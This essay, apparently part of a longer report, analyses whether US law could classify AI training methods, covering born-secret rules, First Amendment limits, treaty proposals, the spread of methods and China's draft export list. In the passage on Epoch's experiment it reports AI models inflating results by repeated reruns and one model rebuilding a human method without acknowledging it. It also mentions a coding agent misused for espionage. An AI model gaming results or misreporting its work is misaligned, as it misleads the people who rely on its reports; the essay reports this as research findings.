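But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from the emergency powers. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the June order and argued that this exemption protects Fable's answers. A research paper is a much clearer example of informational material than a chatbot's answer. The Treasury, which runs the sanctions, applies the exemption only to material that already exists, so the government could probably still stop the laboratory from developing a new method with a sanctioned Chinese institute.

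Bullock rates export controls, emergency powers and the Defense Production Act among the more promising laws. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make AI companies report on their models. The government might be able to use it to demand the laboratory's memo, but having the memo wouldn't give officials the power to stop the laboratory from posting it online.

### Can a chatbot's answer be Restricted Data?

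The Atomic Energy Act may matter more for what AI models write than for how companies train them. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University point out that the definition of Restricted Data doesn't depend on where the information comes from. If a model combines public facts into a correct bomb design, its answer could be born secret, just as the government said Howard Morland's article was.

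They distinguish between closed and open-weight models. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. If people could extract nuclear secrets from such a model, the weights themselves, or the part that holds the secrets, might be Restricted Data. The Attorney General could then ask a court to stop the release, which would matter because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

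Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" that the Act would make a developer liable for such an answer, even if the model had used only public sources. That seems too high, because prosecutors would have to prove the company's state of mind, at least that it had "reason to believe" the answer would do harm. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could infer this from the companies' own public warnings about nuclear and other weapons. They also argue that the judge in the *Progressive* case, having found the article dangerous, more or less assumed that the magazine had reason to believe it would do harm.

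But officials had specifically told the magazine that its article was dangerous. A company that warns about future models in general, and installs filters because of the danger, has had no such notice about a particular answer. Officials also would not have made the written decision that the Department of Energy's regulation requires for private information. The company would be in much more trouble if the department wrote to it about a particular model and it released the weights anyway.

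The Atomic Energy Act causes a more immediate problem for safety testing. Testers need to ask a model for bomb designs to find out whether it will provide them. If it gives a correct one, the answer may be Restricted Data as soon as the model produces it. The testers probably wouldn't have committed a crime, since they mean no harm, but the company would have a nuclear secret in its test records, where employees without clearances could read it.

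The testers may not know this, because they would need secret information to check the answer. An official who tells them it is right has confirmed the secret, as the government did in its affidavits against *The Progressive*. So a company can't do this testing properly without the government's help, and both sides need people with clearances.

Zhang and Henderson want officials to publish clear thresholds and guidance, because private conversations may be enough for a few large companies, but smaller developers will eventually build equally capable models. They want the tests to include AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research. They also warn that the federal Act may override state laws on the same subject, such as parts of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties.

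None of this would make the training method secret. The same method could train a model on nuclear physics or on recipes.

### Would the Constitution allow a new law?

The government would probably need a new statute to stop the laboratory from publishing. In 2025, Mark and Scher examined how the courts might treat such a statute. They favour classifying dangerous AI research but still found serious legal obstacles to it, which gives their conclusions some extra weight.

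Their paper has two versions. One says that the First Amendment "likely" protects algorithms but not model weights. The other, Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, names Mark as the sole author and Scher as supervisor. Its abstract says only that the amendment "may" give algorithms or outputs some protection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published this second version, says that the topic is outside its team's expertise and that the paper is a starting point for future work.

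Mark and Scher first ask whether algorithms are speech. Engineers write training algorithms, read them, argue about them and teach them in graduate courses, much as Daniel Bernstein did with his cipher. A large model, by contrast, has perhaps trillions of weights, and nobody discusses them one by one or uses them to express an idea to another person. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which the appeals court in *Bernstein* left out of its ruling.

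They add that research inside a company might get less protection than academic research, but this is doubtful because the weaker protection for "commercial speech" mainly concerns advertising, and a technical memo isn't advertising. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about companies that sold data on doctors' prescriptions, the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech.

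Mark and Scher also compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans are partly expressive and partly functional. The comparison supports the researchers' case more than the government's. A city can forbid anyone to build an unsafe tower, but it would struggle to stop an architecture journal from printing the plans. Similarly, a law against training a certain kind of model would be easier to defend than a law against describing how to train it.

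They argue that enforcing a classification law would be a "classic" prior restraint, an outright ban on publication, so the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test. By contrast, they say a licensing system for releasing models could survive if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and if officials had to justify each refusal.

The Pentagon Papers test applies if the government asks for an injunction, but it would not directly apply if Congress relied instead on punishing people after they publish. Such a law would still single out speech for its subject, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it.

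Finally, they argue that only Congress can authorise such a system. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required an agency to show clear permission from Congress before making decisions of great economic and political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. An agency that claimed an old law about something else allowed it to classify AI research would probably lose.

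Mark and Scher also want Congress to exempt the new agency from much of the usual rulemaking process, such as public comments and White House review, because AI changes too quickly for it. But rules written quickly and without outside criticism are more likely to be vague, which would make the law harder to defend against a First Amendment challenge.

### A one-sentence law

A definition modelled on the 1954 Atomic Energy Act might read: "Restricted AI data means all data concerning the design, training or operation of artificial intelligence systems capable of causing catastrophic harm, except data that the Secretary of Commerce has released." The rules on intent, "reason to believe" and injunctions would be the same as for nuclear data.

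Three cases illustrate how this would apply: the laboratory's memo, a professor who discovers the same method with a foundation grant and wants to post a preprint (a paper not yet reviewed by a journal), and an AI system that discovers it while running experiments overnight.

A criminal law is too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. People enriching uranium know they are doing it, but a researcher who finds a cheaper way to train models can't know whether it concerns a "catastrophic" system, because the same method may work for a model that sorts photographs and one that designs viruses. But judges usually ask whether the law was clear enough for the person in front of them. The laboratory, which builds some of the world's most powerful models, would struggle to argue that it didn't know its memo was covered. The professor, who has tested her method only on small models,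 would have a good case until an official wrote to warn her. The engineers who left the AI system running may not know that it has found anything.

Overbreadth is a bigger problem. A court can strike down a whole law if it forbids a great deal of protected speech compared with what the government may legitimately ban. This definition covers university courses, news reports about the size of a company's next model and papers showing that a training method makes models deceptive. Officials could therefore hide the evidence that people need to judge whether AI is dangerous. The requirement of intent or "reason to believe" would protect most of these teachers, reporters and researchers from prison. It would give less protection to someone whom officials had warned and were trying to stop with an injunction.

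Congress could narrow the definition to a list of specific techniques. But publishing the list would show foreign laboratories where to look, while American researchers wouldn't know what to avoid if it were kept secret. Admiral Inman's proposal for cryptography had the same problem, and he never solved it.

Even if Congress wrote a narrow enough definition, the law would still face strict scrutiny. The government could probably show a compelling interest. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing most of the tactical work. This is much better evidence than Mark and Scher had when they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power.

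Narrow tailoring is harder to show, because the government can reduce the danger without silencing researchers. It can test models before release, make companies guard their weights and restrict sales of advanced chips. Woodward and Rogoyski think that much of the near-term risk comes from how companies deploy and contain their models, which a secrecy law would not address. Mark and Scher reply that the Supreme Court doesn't demand perfect tailoring. That is true, but banning discussion of a subject is a strange first step when officials haven't tried the more direct measures.

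The memo would be the easiest for the government to classify. The laboratory already wants to keep its method from rivals, so the law would mainly change which employees may read about it. But if half the engineers are foreigners who can't get clearance, the laboratory may be unable to use its own discovery. Its main complaint might concern property rather than speech. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government must pay for such property if it takes it.

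The preprint is a much harder case for the government, which would need an injunction and would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test to get one. The harm is far from certain, because methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, and even the professor can't be sure hers is useful. For the preprint to cause harm, a foreign laboratory would have to read it, believe it, use it to train a dangerous model and then use that model to hurt somebody.

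Officials could argue that the harm would come much sooner than in the *Progressive* case. A country that learned how a hydrogen bomb works still had to build factories, while a company with a large data centre could try the professor's method within days. But trying the method is not itself the damage that the test requires, so a court should refuse to block a paper on cheaper training. It might well block a paper that explained how to make a popular open-weight model give anyone instructions for a deadly virus, if the government could prove that the instructions worked.

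If the AI system finds the method overnight, the file becomes secret before anyone has read it. Legal scholars disagree about whether such a text is anyone's speech and, if so, whose. The law professor Peter Salib thinks AI outputs are not protected speech. He cites some scholars who attribute them to the programmers and others who think the law doesn't rule out rights for a sufficiently complex AI.

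TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) avoids this question by relying on the reader's rights. The Supreme Court has held that Americans have a right to receive ideas, including foreign propaganda, and TechFreedom argues that the origin of the text makes no difference. This argument is stronger for a published text than for a file that nobody has asked to see, since an order to keep such a file secret would restrict very little speech. But an engineer who has read and understood the file and wants to explain it at a conference would be speaking for herself, and the government would have to treat her like the professor.

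The criminal part of the law would be almost useless here, because nobody can have reason to believe anything about a discovery they don't know exists. To comply, a company would have to search everything its AI systems write for possible secrets.

### What supporters could say for it

A narrower version of the law would deserve serious consideration, because some future method might let a small group build a very dangerous model with ordinary computers. Governments can control plutonium and uranium even after ideas for nuclear weapons leak. If an AI method needed no rare materials, secrecy would be one of the few controls left, and punishing the author after publication would be too late.

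Congress could hold hearings and make findings about that danger. Courts might then defer to Congress, as the Supreme Court did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. Justice White's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case left that possibility open.

Supporters could add that the government already restrains AI research through private requests and letters. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the June order to Anthropic and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). A statute with public standards, a judge and a deadline would treat companies more fairly and give outsiders something to challenge.

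This is a good argument for a statute, but not for a born-secret rule, which would make a whole subject secret before any official or judge had considered how dangerous a particular method was.

### Narrower designs

Congress could reach some of the same information with less legal risk.

| Design | Whom it would bind | Legal advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Companies and employees who sign | They have agreed to secrecy, as Frank Snepp did | Others may find the same method independently |
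| Security clearances | People who need access to secret work | The government may decide whom it trusts with its own secrets | Most foreign researchers could not take part |
| Funding conditions | People who accept government money or computing power | Researchers can decline the offer | The richest companies don't need it |
| Time-limited review | Authors in a few defined fields | A short delay restricts less speech than a ban | It is still a prior restraint |
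| Compensation | Nobody; it would accompany the other measures | It answers the claim that the government has taken property | Money can't replace a lost chance to speak |

Contracts are the safest of these options in court. The government could offer a laboratory money, computing power or help against foreign spies in return for keeping a few methods secret. Funding conditions are similar, but the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) that the government may not use them to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme.

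The Commerce Department tried something like a clearance system in June, when it eased its order to Anthropic. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the department let a list of "certain trusted partners" use the Mythos model without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. This was much more practical than banning every foreigner, but it also let officials choose which companies could use the best model. A similar list for algorithms would let them choose who could do the best research. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable a few days later, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

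Of these designs, only time-limited review would cover the professor. The Supreme Court described the necessary safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and prove that the film isn't protected speech.

Congress might require authors in one or two dangerous areas of AI to send a paper to an agency two weeks before posting it. If the agency objected, it would have only days to persuade a judge to delay publication, and any order would expire after three months unless renewed. The agency would pay for proven losses. This resembles what Inman suggested for cryptography in 1979, and it would probably have the best chance of any compulsory system of being upheld. The judge should still apply the Pentagon Papers test, so the government would win only rarely. A power to delay a few extremely dangerous papers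 is about as much as the First Amendment seems to allow.

The standards would also have to be public. The administration's "voluntary framework" for early access to advanced models is a poor example because officials reportedly finished it in early August 2026 and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress.

### Congress in 2026

On June 18, 2026, a bipartisan group of members of Congress questioned how the administration uses its existing powers in a letter to the Commerce Secretary about the Anthropic order. They called the order "a significant new application" of export controls to AI that raised important questions for the whole industry (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

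At least one bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would require more openness about AI training. A bipartisan group introduced it in the House, and it would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules for what developers must disclose. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), companies would have to provide information about where their training data comes from and how they train their models. If the bill passed, a secrecy law would have to be reconciled with it, or a company could be required to publish a description of its method and face a criminal penalty for doing so.

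Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test. If a court rules that a company's description of how it trains its models is protected speech, which the government can't compel, researchers who want to publish such descriptions can cite the ruling too.

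## Would secrecy slow the spread of AI algorithms?

If Congress passed a secrecy law for AI and the courts upheld it, a laboratory that had found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power would have to keep its method secret. Whether this held back a hostile country would depend on how soon someone there could find, buy or steal the same idea.

The most detailed plans for restricting AI algorithms come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its researchers think AI development will probably end in human extinction if it continues as it is, so they are willing to give up a lot of useful science to stop it.

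### A treaty against research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. Superintelligence here means an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. These limits are strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations for its R1 model.

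Limits on computing power would not stay effective on their own, because engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it.

One discovery can have the same effect much faster. By the same estimate, the transformer cut the calculations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The laboratory's tenfold reduction would equal slightly more. The treaty leaves groups of chips unmonitored up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Those chips would take two years to train a model using 10²⁴ calculations. With the new method, they could train an equally capable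 model in about ten weeks.

The treaty would therefore also restrict research. It covers training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce its cost, ways to spread training over many small sites, and improvements in AI chips and chip manufacturing. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

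Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, but their treaty would go further by forbidding some research. Under the Act, a physicist could work out a new enrichment method at home, but the law restricted what she could do with it afterwards.

A new international body would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. In an emergency, its director-general could change the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could also veto the body's decisions, so an American professor might remain banned from a subject because China had vetoed a change.

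Under the treaty, American and Chinese officials could look for cheating by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get asylum. Inspectors would also compare the code for larger training runs with a list of approved techniques. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

A country that suspected another could request an inspection, which would have to begin within 24 hours of approval. But the United States and China would both have to approve it, so the two countries most worth inspecting could each block inspections of their own laboratories.

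Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without anyone noticing, but expect intelligence agencies to spot larger projects, which need many experts and chips.

American secrecy rules cannot stop foreign scientists from making the same discovery, but the treaty would if their governments enforced it. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that in 2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign.

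### Guarding the methods companies already have

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), the institute's research agenda, is much less specific about secrecy. Barnett and Scher think that governments and companies may need to restrict the publication of high-risk "algorithmic secrets", meaning methods that make powerful models cheaper to train or give them new abilities. They also want companies to protect these methods better against theft, which they suspect has received less attention than the theft of model weights.

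The agenda is mostly a list of about 400 questions, so it does not forbid anything or name an official to decide what should be secret. Barnett and Scher suggest ranking secrets by how much computing power they save. They think AI companies are probably best placed to do this because the companies know the methods, although outsiders may have better incentives to judge the methods honestly. They leave open how anyone would detect a theft and what could limit the spread of a method once it was out.

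The agenda and the treaty also conflict to some extent. Tight security keeps spies out, but it makes it harder for China to check that an American laboratory has stopped doing forbidden research. Barnett and Scher recognise this and ask whether some kinds of security might do harm.

### Bombs, ciphers and training methods

Mark and Scher compare AI chips to the material in a nuclear bomb, and algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison is useful, but it supports controls on chips more than controls on ideas. They suggest that the born-secret rule may have helped to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists. But the difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium explains why terrorists don't have these weapons at least as well, since the basic ideas have been public for decades.

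The table compares the conditions that did most to decide how well secrecy worked in the earlier cases.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons, 1940s and 1950s | Cryptography, 1970s and 1980s | AI algorithms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who know | Many of the world's experts, most of them in one project | A few dozen researchers outside government | Thousands of staff at competing companies, plus academics |
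| Scarce materials | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None | Large numbers of advanced chips, though each model needs fewer every year |
| Defining the subject | Fairly easy for weapons, hard for the physics behind them | Fairly easy, though the mathematics has other uses | Hard, because one method can train harmless and dangerous models |
| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine | Small at first, then large | Very large |
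| Foreign capability | Soviet physicists were excellent but short of uranium | Britain had some of the main ideas first | Chinese companies are months behind |
| Is one leak enough? | No, because a country still needs material and factories | Often, for anyone with enough computers | Often, for a rival with chips and skilled staff |

AI is like nuclear weapons mainly because it needs scarce equipment, and this similarity weakens as training gets cheaper. In most other ways, AI is closer to cryptography, or harder to control than either.

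Scher and colleagues counted the names on technical reports to estimate how many people could contribute to frontier research. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5, Google 1,135 to Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek 199 to V3. Allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they estimated that the leading companies employed about 5,000 technical staff in 2025. They put the number of critical people at a few hundred. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

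A government could keep track of a few hundred people, but they work for competing companies that try to hire them away from each other. Many of the leading American companies are in California, where an employer generally can't stop someone from joining a rival. An engineer who moves may try to keep the old employer's secrets but will still remember which approaches failed.

An idea is also much easier to steal than a model. The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte or more, so a company can watch for unusually large data transfers. A training method may fit in a few sentences that a spy can memorise.

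### How fast methods have spread

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in preview on September 12, 2024. The company revealed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and that o1 did better when it had more time to think. OpenAI kept the details of the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later, on January 20, 2025, and it performed about as well on many tests. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper explaining the method.

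The central idea is that a model tries the same mathematics problem several times and a program checks the final answers. If two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. The right attempts are therefore 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts. After many thousands of problems, the model learns to check its work and try another approach when it gets stuck. DeepSeek's researchers also described two approaches that had failed, which could save other laboratories some time.

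The secret probably lasted longer than four months. Reuters reported on a forerunner of OpenAI's project in November 2023, so the company may have kept some of the important ideas to itself for more than a year. Rivals seem to have caught up quickly once o1's release showed them that the approach worked. OpenAI could have kept its lead longer by not releasing o1, but then it couldn't have sold the model.

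DeepSeek also had a head start, having published its method of comparing attempts with the group's average in February 2024, before o1 came out. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. If that is true, R1 was not a fully independent discovery. But a secrecy law for research papers would not have stopped this kind of copying.

The gap between the two countries' models may have narrowed since then. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States unilaterally stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. One of Reuters' sources on the NSA's requests said that by December 2026 some estimates had put the gap at only 90 days.

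These figures compare finished models, so they are only a rough guide to how long a method stays secret. A Chinese company might match an American model by using a different method. It might also know the American method and still be behind because it has fewer chips.

Some important methods came from outside large companies. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In October 2024 the contest produced Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights during training. It evens out each adjustment so that a few strong patterns in the data don't dominate. Muon cut the record training time by 21 per cent, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

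By July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot had used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. The code was public, so Moonshot didn't need to steal it. To keep Muon from China, the American government would have had to recognise its importance when it was still a trick for training toy models, and then stop people who had signed no secrecy agreement from publishing it.

### Can an AI model find the secret again?

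In all the earlier cases, people made the independent discoveries. If AI models could make them too, a rival might be able to rediscover a secret method by buying enough computing time.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a direct test by the research group Epoch AI. The group chose a recent human discovery, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked two leading models that had never seen the paper describing it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, or about four months on one AI chip, and no internet access. Each had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

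Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement, but it also made training much slower. After correcting for this and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task, Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

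Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. A company using these models to rediscover a rival's secret would have to check everything they reported.

Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

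The test is good evidence that in the autumn of 2026 a rival could not get another laboratory's secret just by asking a publicly available model. But it covered only one discovery and used a modest amount of computing power. It also left out the human experts a real rival would employ, who could drop bad ideas early.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents the main questions of two papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A related post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, says the agents lacked creativity and judgement, among other things, but suggests that better training might supply them.

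These limits may not last. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the Import AI newsletter, describes PostTrainBench, which tests whether an AI agent can improve another model by training it further. The best score rose from 9.9 per cent to 23.2 per cent in about six months. This task is easier than inventing a method because the agent can use known techniques. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

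If AI models become good at rediscovering secret ideas, how long an idea stays secret will depend less on how many people know it and more on who can run a capable model. OpenAI and Anthropic have each already found weaknesses in cryptography while testing their own models. To protect a training method, a government would then also have to stop other people's models from searching for it. That would mean restricting much of ordinary AI research, because a search for a cheaper training method looks much the same whether or not somebody has already found one.

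Trying to hide a method could help rivals find it. If a laboratory suddenly stops publishing on one subject, or sells a model at a price its rivals can't explain, they can use that clue to direct their own models' search.

### What a few months would buy

Supporters of secrecy can accept all this and still argue that a short delay is useful. In the laboratory's case, a rival with the same chips would be at a tenfold disadvantage until it learned the method. That could matter a great deal if, for instance, the laboratory was about to train a model that could find and fix weaknesses in the country's power grid.

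The delay has a limit, though. If training costs keep falling by two-thirds each year, a rival that never found this method would reach the same efficiency in about two years through other improvements. The laboratory would presumably keep improving too, so it might stay ahead, but keeping one method secret would not be enough to preserve its lead.

Faster research makes the value of a delay harder to judge. If AI made research four times as fast, a four-month lead would equal sixteen months of progress at the old pace. But if the rival's research sped up as much, the rival would also find the method in a quarter of the time, and the two effects would roughly cancel out. Secrecy would help the leader most if only the leader had AI capable of doing the research. The model itself would then be a more important secret than any of the methods behind it.

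The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. When a company finds a weakness in a cipher, the clear next step is to replace the cipher, but there is no similar remedy for a cheaper training method. A few months could let officials prepare safety tests or negotiate with China, but only if they had started before the secret came out. One of the unanswered questions Barnett and Scher list is how much time a pause would need to provide.

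Supporters can also point out that a company needs more than a published idea to develop a frontier model. The draft treaty's definition of a training method covers the choice of data, the design of the model and how engineers divide the work between chips, as well as the learning algorithm. A company has to get all of these right together. In a 2025 interview, David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated that fewer than 150 people could be trusted to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget.

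Epoch's findings lend this some support, since models that had the paper still failed to match its results. They are weaker evidence about people. DeepSeek's engineers needed far less than a paper to build a reasoning model. Tacit knowledge probably protects AI methods from small groups with little experience, as it did with nuclear weapons, but China has many experienced engineers.

If lack of know-how is the real obstacle to copying AI algorithms, a ban on papers targets the wrong source. The government would do better to help companies protect their internal code, experiment records and staff, from which others could learn the details that papers leave out.

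Companies already have commercial reasons to keep their algorithms secret. Barnett and Scher note that important methods increasingly go unpublished because they are valuable. A secrecy law would therefore mostly affect academics and companies that release their work, which includes much of the research that everyone else builds on.

However, a company's interests differ slightly from the government's. A company may be happy to publish a method once its competitors have it, even if terrorists don't. It may also spend too little on security, because it would suffer only part of the harm from a theft. These are reasonable grounds for requiring companies to guard a few methods carefully, but not for treating the whole subject as secret.

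### China's draft list

China's government is considering narrower controls, although the First Amendment doesn't constrain it. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The others are in biomedicine and solar power.

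The draft would ban the export of some technologies, such as AI techniques for generating malicious code and changing it to avoid detection. It would require a licence for others, such as techniques for using AI to find software vulnerabilities. The public had until November 15 to comment. Until the final list takes effect, anyone who wants to sell or license a listed technology abroad must first register the deal with the commerce ministry.

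The draft does not cover technology that is already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. According to the state news agency Xinhua (2026), companies that want to release an AI technology as open source would get a licence almost automatically. It is less clear what a researcher would have to do before first publishing a restricted technique in a paper. The exemption for published information in the old American arms rules had a similar gap.

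AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to a company that installs a restricted model overseas, but not to one that lets foreigners use it over the internet. This would protect the weights and code while allowing Chinese companies to keep their foreign customers. A rival could still train its own model on the restricted model's answers, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing.

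The ministry's stated aims include keeping AI under human control and preventing dangerous techniques from spreading. It probably also wants to keep valuable technology away from American competitors. Chinese companies have gained users and influence by releasing their models openly, so a broad secrecy rule would weaken one of their main advantages.

In a published question-and-answer session (2026), the ministry's spokesperson also promised to take technologies off the list once they were no longer advanced. AI methods could reach that point within a year or two.
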